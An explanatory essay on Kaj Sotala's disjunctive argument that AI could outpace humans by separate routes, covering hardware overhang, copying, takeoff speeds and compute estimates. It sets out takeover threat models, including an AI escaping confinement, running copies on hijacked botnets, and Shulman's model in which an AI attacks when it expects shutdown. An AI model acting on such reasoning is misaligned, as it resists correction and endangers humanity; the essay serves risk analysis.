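# Separate routes by which AI could outpace humans: hardware, copying, coordination, speed, algorithms and self-modification

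## The argument and where it came from

The disjunctive argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that AI could outpace humans by any of several separate routes, and that closing one would leave the others open. In logic, a "disjunctive" statement has the form "A or B or C". The argument deals mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and work in a wide range of domains, including new ones, at or above the human level. The researcher Kaj Sotala began to set out the routes in 2010 and revised them several times up to 2018. He has had ties to the University of Helsinki and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI.

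AI could outpace humans by about seven routes. The world may already have far more computing power than newly invented AI software needs, which is called hardware overhang. Software is easy to copy. Groups of AIs may work together better than groups of people do. An AI may think faster than a person, gain from better algorithms on the same machines, or avoid errors common in human reasoning. It may also be able to rewrite itself.

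### One chain or several branches

Writers on AI risk have often described a single scenario in which a research group builds an AGI, and the AGI becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human), escapes from its creators and takes over the world. Critics answer that the conclusion follows only if every event in the chain happens. The AGI might be unable to escape its confinement, or it might escape but gain power so slowly that people notice and switch it off. Either would prevent the takeover, so the critics consider the whole analysis refuted.

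In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a series of blog posts from 2016, Sotala replied that there are multiple pathways to disaster and that each could be sufficient by itself, so people who want to keep AI under control would have to deal with all of them. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a preview of his later chapter on the subject, he granted that critics are right to point out the "burdensome details" in a very specific scenario, and proposed that the case should no longer rest on just one.

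Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* was published in 2018, and a Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, followed in 2024. Sotala divides the argument for AI risk into two claims. The capability claim is that an AI could become able to seriously harm human welfare. The value claim is that an AI might act on values that conflict with humanity's. He borrows a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes, from the risk analysts Barrett and Baum. In this tree, catastrophe requires both claims to be true. The separate routes Sotala describes fall under the capability claim, so a reader who expects AI to share human values can accept all of them and still reject the conclusion about risk.

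He also relaxes other parts of the story. An AI might gain freedom of action by escaping, by being released by its owners for profit, or by giving a company advice that has been right so often that nobody dares to overrule it, even though the AI is still formally confined. These alternatives matter to the argument about danger, but whether AI can outpace people depends only on the capability claim.

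### From a list of advantages to a set of takeoffs

The word "disjunction" appeared in this debate before Sotala's papers. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online over how suddenly AI might surpass people. Their collected debate includes Yudkowsky's essay "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." and a summary by Sotala.

In the short conference paper *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) began by objecting that people used "superintelligence" loosely and didn't specify how a machine would reach it. He sorted the possible routes under four headings: hardware, self-improvement and mental architecture, other advantages of software, and human handicaps. He placed copying under the other advantages of software, and suggested there that an AI may be better pictured as an entire society of perfectly coordinated agents than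 as one genius against the rest of humanity. He also counted advantages unrelated to intelligence in the ordinary sense, because he was concerned with whether people could anticipate and control such a system, and an opponent that is only faster or more numerous is already hard to control.

A year later Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract, gave four reasons to expect a fast takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it:

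- Software can run at high serial speed, meaning that it can perform successive steps of thought faster than a brain can.
- Copies of an AI can fill whatever hardware it is able to buy or hack.
- Developers can edit and test AIs as quickly and precisely as they edit other software.
- An AI that designs AI better than its own programmers do can improve the very thing that does the improving.

Anna Salamon and Nick Bostrom judged the range of scenarios without a fairly rapid takeoff to be comparatively small, though not negligible. Their factors resemble Sotala's channels, but they combine them. Their abstract describes a large population of sped-up AIs that improve themselves in quick cycles, which involves several of the factors at once. This supports a fast transition if the factors occur together, but gives little reason to think that any one of them would be enough alone. Luke Muehlhauser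 and Salamon published a chapter under almost the same title in 2012.

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives the fullest catalogue of these routes. It uses "digital mind" for any mind that runs on a computer, whether engineers build it from scratch or copy it from a human brain (an "upload"). It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Optimization power is broader. It is the agent's general ability to achieve its goals, and it includes allies and resources as well as mental faculties. An advantage is any factor that may lead digital minds to accumulate more optimization power than humans have. The list therefore includes copying and co-operation, although neither makes an individual mind more intelligent.

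He kept four categories and rearranged them:

- Hardware advantages cover serial speed, parallel processing and memory.
- Self-improvement covers better algorithms, new mental modules (parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information) and the power to edit one's own motivation, for instance to remove boredom.
- Co-operative advantages cover copying, co-operation without conflicts of interest, richer communication and the transfer of whole skills from mind to mind.
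- Human handicaps cover faulty heuristics, the habit of modelling every other mind as if it were human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful.

Sotala then reduces the list to two underlying conditions, which may be the most useful part of the survey. Processing power depends on hardware continuing to improve, and copying depends on there being enough machines to run the copies. Nearly everything else depends on whether minds are easy to understand and modify. He takes seriously the possibility that they are not. General intelligence might have a compact theory, as gravitation does, or it might be a "swiss army knife" of special tricks that can only be improved slowly and piece by piece. If it is the second, the advantages from new modules, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills would all weaken together, while those from serial speed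 and plain copying would remain. The advantages are therefore much less independent than the length of the list suggests, and Sotala calls it an open question how far digital minds could realise them.

The 2012 survey had classified the ways in which AGIs might be better. The next version, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a journal survey that grew out of a 2013 technical report, classifies the processes by which AGIs might suddenly pull ahead. It sorts them by quantity of hardware, quality of hardware and quality of software. Quantity of hardware leads to a hardware overhang, in which enough cheap computers already exist to run thousands or millions of AGIs when the program is created. Quality of hardware leads to a speed explosion, in which fast-thinking machines repeatedly design faster hardware and run on it. Quality of software leads to an intelligence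 explosion, in which an AI designs a more capable AI, which designs a still more capable one. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that several of these could happen at once and feed into each other.

They also describe a slow case, in which AGIs take over more and more jobs because they do them more cheaply, people come to rely on them, and replacing them becomes ever harder. The 2016 blog series listed this gradual shift of power alongside the three explosive processes, making four routes to a decisive advantage. The 2018 chapter arranged the routes in a diagram whose branches are joined by "or". An individual takeoff, in which a single AI comes to dominate humanity, can begin with an overhang, a speed explosion or an intelligence explosion. In a collective takeoff, a community of AIs that trade and share discoveries with one another outgrows human society, although no single member is far ahead of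 the rest. The remaining branches are the gradual transfer of power and what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, discussed below. A box around the three kinds of individual takeoff shows that each can contribute to the others.

In the chapter, Sotala calls these three "more AI", "faster AI" and "smarter AI" and matches them respectively to the collective, speed and quality forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's third chapter, summarises the three forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts, and improves when it gains members or better organisation. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice. The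 match is loose, because Bostrom describes kinds of mind and Sotala describes processes that lead to them. Sotala and Yampolskiy note in their survey that an overhang could lead to faster minds as easily as to more of them.

None of these classifications has exactly the seven channels as its headings. The table shows where each channel falls.

| Channel | Sotala, 2012 | Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015 | Sotala, 2018 chapter |
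|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | A circumstance that strengthens other advantages | Quantity of hardware | Individual or collective takeoff |
| Copying | Co-operation | Within the overhang | "More AI" |
| Coordination | Co-operation | A side remark on trading AGIs | Collective takeoff |
| Speed | Hardware | Quality of hardware | "Faster AI" |
| Better algorithms | Self-improvement | A possible trigger of the overhang | Contributes to all three individual takeoffs |
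| Thinking better than people | Human handicaps; new mental modules | No heading | Within "smarter AI" |
| Self-modification | Self-improvement | Quality of software | "Smarter AI" |

The later schemes have no separate category for freedom from bias, and they treat copying as part of the overhang, although an AI could also copy itself onto computers rented at the market price. A scheme of takeoffs is suited to studying sudden change, but the older catalogue is better for assessing what each advantage is worth by itself because it divides the advantages more finely.

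### What it means to outpace people

A route is enough on its own if it takes AI past a chosen threshold while the AI stays at human level in every other respect. Whether a route meets this test depends heavily on the threshold, and the literature uses at least three.

The lowest bar is a single human expert. An AGI comes close to it by definition, so a small advantage is enough to clear it. Sotala calculates that a mind that thinks 10% faster than an equally skilled person gains more than an extra month of thought each year. That advantage eventually wins a contest against one rival with the same resources, but it counts for very little against a laboratory with a staff of hundreds.

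A large research organisation is a harder standard, and an important one because organisations produce more new technology than individuals do. Salamon and Bostrom place the start of self-improvement at about this level, where the AI does better design work than the whole team that developed it. Some sceptics doubt that passing this bar would change much. Sotala discusses an objection by Bach, who regards corporations, churches, governments and universities as intelligent agents already more powerful than any individual, and who argues that AGI would make them stronger but not different in kind. Sotala answers that organisations can hire more people to work in parallel but cannot speed up their thinking or design new mental modules, and that they lose efficiency as they grow and can be captured by smaller groups inside them. The list is fair, but it does not yet show that a digital mind with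 just one of the advantages organisations lack would outperform them.

The highest bar is humanity as a whole, with its institutions, accumulated knowledge and division of labour. Sotala uses this bar when he describes the central risk as digital minds collectively coming to hold more optimization power than humanity while pursuing very different goals. Heylighen, one of the sceptics in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, thinks that the distributed intelligence of many minds in a social system will always outmatch that of an individual mind. If he is right, a solitary AI cannot surpass humanity as a whole, however clever it is. His objection is weaker against a large population of AIs, which would itself be a social system.

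The other half of the definition is how long AI takes to pass a given bar. It might take days, years or decades, and people's chances of responding depend on which. Sotala and Yampolskiy take three scenarios from Bugaj and Goertzel. In the capped intelligence scenario, something holds all AGIs at a level roughly comparable with humans. In a soft takeoff, AGIs become far more powerful than people, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with them as they do. In a hard takeoff, an AGI gains effective control of the world before there is time to correct errors. Bugaj and Goertzel reserved "hard" for takeoffs lasting months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy extend it to a few years or less, because they think even that might be too short for society to react. The disjunctive argument is mainly an argument against the capped scenario, since blocking one channel doesn't cap capability if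 the others stay open.

Hard and soft takeoffs are also not entirely distinct. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a takeoff that looks soft for its first ten years, gives people a false sense of security, and then turns hard after a hardware breakthrough.

In the conclusion of the 2012 survey, Sotala wrote that hard takeoff may have received a disproportionate share of attention. He accepted the usual reason for studying it, that it is conservative to assume a digital mind could reach superintelligence within weeks or hours, because this leaves the least time to prepare. But he thought the dispute over its plausibility distracts people from digital minds that develop over years or decades, which he also considered dangerous. Such minds might stay weak for a long time until a breakthrough suddenly strengthened them, or rival coalitions might hold each other in check until something upset the balance.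 The survey with Yampolskiy also reports the argument that a soft takeoff could be just as bad as a hard one, because it would leave time for many competing AGIs to appear, and those least burdened with goals such as respect for human values might win.

A longer period gives slow advantages time to accumulate, so a channel too weak to matter within a month might matter within twenty years. But it also gives people time to respond with better institutions, defences and tools, and the level AI must reach to outpace them may rise.

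### World domination, catastrophe and crucial capabilities

Discussions of AI risk often define the threshold for danger by how much power an AI has. Bostrom's threshold is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Sotala considers this stronger than necessary for disaster, since an AI that destroyed most of humanity and perished in the attempt would have caused a catastrophe without dominating the world. He therefore adds a lower threshold, major strategic advantage, meaning advantages sufficient "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Under the definition he adopts, a catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths.

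He gives two practical reasons for the lower threshold. If safety researchers study only world domination, their work will look irrelevant to anyone who considers domination very unlikely. And some defences might stop an AI from dominating the world but not from killing millions.

An AI below the level of domination could still have grounds to attack. Sotala uses a simple model from Carl Shulman. Let P be the probability that an attack succeeds, as the AI estimates it, and let U stand for the expected value of an outcome by the AI's own lights. A rational AI attacks if

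P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Solving for P gives the threshold:

P > [U(cooperation) − U(failure)] / [U(success) − U(failure)].

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and continued cooperation 40. It then attacks only when its chance of success exceeds 40%. If it expects a rival AI to seize control soon, or its makers to shut it down, cooperation might be worth only 5. An attack with a 6% chance of success is then rational, even though the AI's abilities haven't changed. Sotala imagines a world in which many mediocre systems reason like this, each fearing that another will act first, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

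His third notion, crucial capabilities, concerns the range of skills an AI needs. In the familiar argument, an AGI could become superintelligent, and superintelligence would let it take over. Sotala points out that the second step depends only on the abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with just these would be as dangerous as one that surpasses people at everything. His examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and he allows that there may be others nobody has thought of yet. Such capabilities could appear at any point between narrow AI, which works in one domain, and full superintelligence. He makes the same point to those who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions: the AI needs to excel only in the ones that matter for a takeover.

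How much skill an AI needs to pose a major risk depends on the defences it meets. A given ability to design pathogens is a major risk where vaccines and surveillance are poor, and a smaller one where they are good. Superhuman skill may not be necessary. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, written by humans, infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care.

These weaker conditions make it much easier for one channel to be enough. Copying could supply a thousand attackers of ordinary ability where a defender expects ten. Speed could let an AI find and exploit a software flaw before anyone repairs it. Either would be enough alone against a weak defence, whereas controlling the whole world would require success in many domains at once, against opponents who adapt.

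The lower thresholds are easier to meet, but they measure danger rather than superiority. Sotala notes that a person who commands a nuclear power's arsenal can already cause a catastrophe with an ordinary human mind, but that person has not outpaced anyone. Proof that a route could lead to ten million deaths would therefore not settle whether the same route could take AI past a laboratory of a thousand scientists, or past humanity.

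## Hardware overhang: more computing power than the software needs

A hardware overhang builds up when computers keep improving for years while nobody knows how to write the AI software. Once somebody finds out, the machines are already in place, and a simple division gives the number of AIs that can run at once:

number of AIs = installed computing power ÷ computing power that one AI needs

The AIs in this calculation think at human speed. An owner might instead run fewer of them faster, if the software allows it.

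Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several earlier works for the idea, including Yudkowsky's essay "Hard Takeoff" (2008). Salamon (2011) wrote that the first AIs may have spare hardware available if software is harder to develop than hardware, and she thought most AI researchers of the time suspected that it was.

### Why late AI would arrive more suddenly

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines this condition. ("Singularity" here means a period of explosively fast AI progress.) Several prominent AI researchers had forecast that cheap computers would exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software would follow within another two decades, producing human-level AI before 2060. Critics usually disputed the software forecast, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind.

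Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his talk with Shulman, argued that human-level AI would arrive fairly gradually if it came early, while hardware was still the limit. Researchers would build the first one as soon as they could afford a large enough computer. It would fill one of the biggest machines in the world and leave little room for further copies, so the number of AIs would grow only as fast as hardware did. If software were the limit instead, hardware would keep improving past the level that a mind needs. By the time somebody solved the programming problem, there would be room for many copies at once, or for faster or larger versions, so a late arrival would be abrupt.

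Sandberg found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect AI to arrive late but smoothly. If this argument is right, people who consider the risk remote because the software is so difficult should expect a more sudden change.

In 2010 the evidence seemed to favour the view that software limited AI more than hardware did. Hardware had become about a billion times more powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often produced larger jumps. Sandberg suspected that the missing insights were rare and came in sequence, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten.

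That evidence is now old. Developers have since found methods whose results improve steadily with more computation, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For these methods at least, hardware has limited progress, and Sandberg expected little overhang in that situation.

### How many minds fit on a machine

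The division requires an estimate of how much computation a mind takes, and such estimates vary widely. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for the human brain and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). With the right software, it could have run 100 minds on Moravec's figure, or a tenth of one on Bostrom's.

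Operations and floating-point operations are different units, with no reliable conversion between them. In his 2012 survey, Sotala gives Moravec's estimate as 10¹¹ FLOPS, probably because he applied a rough rule that FLOPS grow as the 0.8 power of instructions per second. At 10¹¹ FLOPS per mind, the same supercomputer runs 100,000 minds instead of 100.

An upload would need far more computing power than an AGI because it has to reproduce the relevant biological detail of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that running an upload in real time would take 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS. The designers of an AGI could leave out most of that detail because they are free to use any algorithm that works.

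Sotala also estimated how many copies of itself an AI could run on hijacked home computers. The volunteer project Folding@home obtained about 10¹⁵ FLOPS from 290,000 machines, or roughly 3.4 × 10⁹ from each. One study put the largest botnets, networks of computers under an attacker's control, at 350,000 machines. If home computers became a hundred times more powerful, a botnet of that size would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, enough for 12,000 minds that each need 10¹³. Sotala called this estimate relatively conservative, but it depends on his assumption about how much computing power a mind needs, and if each mind needed 10¹⁷ FLOPS, the botnet could run only one.

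### Twenty-five years of thought in eight seconds

The most dramatic figure for an overhang comes from a 2010 paper in which Sotala suggested that researchers might suddenly have AI systems able to think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. Twenty-five years is about 7.9 × 10⁸ seconds, so the claim implies a speedup of about 10⁸. Sotala doesn't show the calculation, but he puts the brain at 10¹¹ operations per second in the same passage, which implies a machine running at about 10¹⁹ operations per second, near the bottom of the range for uploads.

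In his scenario, researchers build a computer large enough to emulate a brain in full biological detail. They study the emulation, learn the principles behind it and write a program that does the same thinking with far less computation. Their computer then has about a hundred million times the computing power the program needs.

This result depends largely on the low estimate of the computing power a brain needs. If a mind needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same machine has only 10⁵ times the necessary power, and 25 years of thought take a little over two hours. If a mind needs 10¹⁷, the same amount of thought takes three months. The result also depends on the researchers finding the efficient program more or less in one step, because a series of partial improvements would use up the surplus gradually.

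The claim also depends on turning all the surplus computing power into speed. A hundred million minds working for eight seconds do 25 years of thinking in total, but none of them thinks for longer than eight seconds. Sotala acknowledges that computers were gaining power mainly by adding parallel processors, which might not make a single mind faster. He replies that the brain also works in parallel, so general intelligence should suit such machines. This is a good reason to expect a mind to run on many processors, but it gives only weak support for a speed 10⁸ times that of a brain.

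### Inventions, training runs and pauses

In Sotala's scenario, enough hardware exists before the software is invented. Overhangs can also arise in two other ways, neither of which depends on a delay in software.

One of them follows from the way developers now make AI. They train a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting it, which takes far more computation than using the finished model for the same length of time, so the machines that trained a model can then run many copies of it. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If that took 100 days (an assumption for illustration), the machines performed about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If a training run of this size produced a mind of human ability, the same machines could run about 600,000 copies of it at 10¹⁴ operations per second each, or about 600 at 10¹⁷.

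This weakens Sandberg's case that an early arrival would be gradual. He assumed that running the first AI would take nearly all the computing power its makers could afford. But training a system takes that much, while running a copy takes much less, so even an AI that arrived as soon as hardware permitted could run as many copies at once. The developer would not have to buy or seize more hardware, though it might have to postpone training its next model.

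A pause in AI development could also create an overhang if governments banned the training of more capable models while manufacturers kept selling chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, there would be nine times as much hardware when training resumed, and developers could move to much larger models at once. The real build-up would probably be smaller, because developers who couldn't train new models would order fewer chips, although companies that sell existing AI services would still want them.

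Slowing hardware as well would prevent the build-up. Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as one possible precaution against a late breakthrough, but he doubted that anyone would want to do it.

### How much computing power exists

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were in operation if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak rate as 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. At that rate, 20 million H100s would perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second.

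The table divides this total, and the supercomputer of 2012, by each estimate of what a mind needs. It ignores the differences between units.

| Estimate | Operations per second for one mind | Minds on the fastest supercomputer of 2012 | Minds on all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain (Moravec, as Sotala converts it) | 10¹¹ | 100,000 | 400 billion |
| Brain (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 400 million |
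| Brain (Bostrom) | 10¹⁷ | 0.1 | 400,000 |
| Upload, lowest estimate | 10¹⁸ | 0.01 | 40,000 |
| Upload, highest estimate | 10²⁵ | none | none |

The two middle estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, while the stock of chips triples in a year. Uncertainty about how much computing power a mind needs therefore matters much more than uncertainty about the number of chips. All the figures are upper limits, because real programs rarely reach a chip's peak rate.

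Counting operations can also mislead because a chip must fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI development, uses memory speed instead of the number of operations to calculate how many AI research agents a developer could run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

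### Few machines stand idle

The main objection to an overhang today is that developers already use nearly all the computing power they can buy, so no large unused stock exists. By May 2026 Epoch AI described the supply of computing power as tight and reported that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, which it would probably not have done if spare machines were easy to find.

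However, Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using about 10% to 15%. The other chips do work such as running smaller companies' models, generating images and choosing what social media users see. These chips are busy, but their owners could switch them to more profitable work.

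OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. A developer with much better software could outbid the present users. Prices would rise as the developer rented more, so the size of this overhang depends on how much the new AI can earn as well as how many operations it needs. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that even an AI with a modest budget could rent a very large amount of computing power for a short time.

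This reserve may not last. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold 20% of the world's AI computing power. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Few chips would then be left for a new AI from one of them to win by outbidding others, so it would have little room to expand unless it also needed much less computation than the models it replaced.

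### Byrnes's argument for a sudden overhang

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects this to happen. *Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots will never become AGI, and that researchers will eventually discover a different, far more efficient method that resembles how the brain learns. Byrnes guesses that an AGI of human ability and speed would then need about one consumer gaming graphics card, both to run and to learn everything from scratch. If so, hardware that is scarce today would become very plentiful as soon as the method worked. He expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of such AGIs, which is close to the table's figure for minds at 10¹⁴ operations per second.

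Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units that start out more or less random and learn. The design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet people have used it, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. This shows that an efficient general learning method exists, but not that it would run well on graphics cards. Byrnes calls the figure of one card a guess based on his views about what the brain computes.

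One reader of the essay asked whether a method so different from today's would need a new type of chip, in which case existing chips would be of little use. Another doubted that current methods are as far behind as Byrnes believes. Several different designs for language models perform about as well as the standard one but not much better, which may mean that most of the gains come from scale.

A third objection concerns memory. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each takes one byte, a mind occupies 100 terabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Storing one mind would take 1,250 H100s, so 20 million of them would hold only 16,000 minds, not 400 million. But identical copies can share the same stored connections. The 1,250 chips perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to run about 25,000 minds at 10¹⁴ each from a single stored copy. The memory limit would therefore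 matter mainly if each AI kept learning separately and had to store its own connections. Byrnes expects his AGIs to learn continuously, so the objection has some force against his version.

The most important disagreement is about whether AI would become efficient or highly capable first. A critic in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* expects developers to get any new method working first on very large computers. On this view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster would have built a system able to automate large parts of AI research. The overhang would then shrink in stages, and people would see it happening.

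Byrnes expects the opposite order, with researchers making the method efficient while it still looks unimpressive, because nobody runs a training job for a year if a few months of work on the program would make it much faster. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research.

The history of language models supports the critic's view, since the models became more capable largely because developers enlarged their training runs. Byrnes replies that we can learn little from this history about a different kind of algorithm. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, although he gives a few examples of them, such as Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

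Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide would be able to train such an AI. If he is right, controls on large data centres would do little to prevent the jump. One commenter suggested that limits on computing power might even lead developers to the new method sooner, by forcing them to look for efficiency instead of building larger models.

### A single jump

An overhang by itself produces a one-time increase in the number of AIs. Suppose efficient software spreads to every existing AI chip within a few months, and the number of human-level AIs rises from zero to 400 million. No unused hardware is then left, so the number can grow only as fast as people or AIs add chips. If the stock of chips triples over the following year, there will be 1.2 billion AIs, but the extra 800 million will run on new chips.

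That growth is still fast, but it has slowed. Epoch AI reports that the amount of computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Its electricity use and cost are also becoming significant. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the consumption of New York City. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported tens of gigawatts, comparable to the consumption of New York State. It also projected that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

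The cost of one data centre shows what expansion would require once the overhang is gone. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, needs about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. If each mind required 10¹⁴ operations per second, the site could run 14 million minds, at a capital cost of about $2,500 each. At 10¹⁷, it could run 14,000, at about $2.5 million each. At the lower requirement, additional AI workers would cost far less than people, giving investors a strong incentive to build more sites. At the higher one, they would cost more to equip than most human workers, and a long plateau might follow the jump.

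More efficient software would let the same machines run more copies of an AI. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects improvements of 10 to 1,000 times before further progress requires slow and expensive changes in hardware. But an AI that needs outside programmers to find these improvements will get them only as fast as humans can do the research.

How sudden the first jump is depends on how the software improves. Sotala and Yampolskiy contrast a long series of upgrades that each add 1% with a single upgrade that takes the software from chimpanzee level to roughly human level. In the first case, employers could replace workers gradually, and people would have time to see the change coming. In the second, the owners of the machines could install the new version on millions of servers at once.

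## Copying: what a large number of identical workers adds

The available hardware limits how many AIs can run, and copying lets their owners reach that limit quickly. By contrast, Sotala counts nine months of gestation and then two or even three decades, depending on the job, before a person can do productive work. He cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise a child to 18 in the United States. A digital mind takes very little time to copy, and the only cost is access to the hardware that runs the copy.

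Hanson guessed in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that the first computer emulation of a human brain might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Copying would also make training cheap, because an owner would train a few machines intensely and then copy the best of them, whereas a university has to start again with each student.

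Copying could also keep workers fresh. Sotala reports Carl Shulman's suggestion that the owner of an upload could save its state while it was rested and motivated, delete the upload when it tired, and start again from the saved state.

### Wages at the cost of the hardware

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what cheap copying would do to wages. He imagined an upload who is a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. If somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, she agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. The copy may even start with a loan for its computer and body, as long as its earnings cover the repayments.

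Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that a copy needs $20,000 for hardware and other necessities. It is clearly worthwhile to keep making copies until there are so many contract lawyers that pay falls to about $20,000. A few willing uploads are enough to cause this, even if most refuse to be copied. Many of the original lawyers then lose their jobs even though the profession has grown, and a large share of its members are copies of one person.

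An AI program with no needs of its own would set an even lower floor, equal to the cost of running it. At the price of the New Carlisle data centre, a mind that needs 10¹⁴ operations per second takes about $2,500 of equipment, or $500 a year before electricity if the equipment lasts five years. A mind that needs 10¹⁷ operations per second costs $500,000 a year, which is too expensive to justify even one copy in most professions.

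Wages might not fall to the floor. Hanson noted that a family of copies might decide centrally how many members to create, so it could charge more and recover the cost of training them. A company that keeps its model secret can do the same, at least until a competitor offers an equally good one. Hanson also expected labour markets to absorb copies slowly, because people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues.

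Cheaper machines can raise or lower human wages. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise. Once computers can do most jobs, they can replace people faster than they raise the value of the remaining work, and wages can fall.

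### How many copies a botnet could run

Sotala's estimate of 12,000 copies on hijacked home computers assumes that a mind needs 10¹³ operations per second. At 10¹¹ the same computers could run 1.2 million copies, and at 10¹⁴ only 1,200.

The size of the botnet is also uncertain. Sotala takes his figure of 350,000 machines from one study, but he cites another in which the effective size of botnets rarely exceeded a few thousand. A botnet of 3,000 machines of the same power could run only about 100 minds at 10¹³ each.

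An AI might be able to multiply legally. It or its owner could keep adding copies as long as each new one earned more than its hardware cost. Lawful growth therefore depends on how much useful work the additional copies do.

### What N workers produce

Ten thousand workers rarely produce 10,000 times as much research as one. Economists often describe the relationship with a law of motion that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

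(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the amount of research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of technology. If β is positive, progress becomes harder as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at the same time.

If N equally skilled workers replace one, research goes N^λ times as fast from any given starting point. With λ = 1, 10,000 workers are 10,000 times as fast as one. With λ = 0.5, they are 100 times as fast, so they do in a year what would take one worker a century. With λ = 0.25, they are only 10 times as fast.

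One reason λ can be below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work. For example, two laboratories may make the same discovery in the same month. This duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes", becomes more common as more researchers enter a field.

Another reason is that some steps have to wait for others. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that nobody can invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He observes that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new generations of chips twice as fast, which suggests that the company expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on earlier ones. For the same reason, Sandberg doubts that 10,000 researchers could do in one year what 1,000 do in ten.

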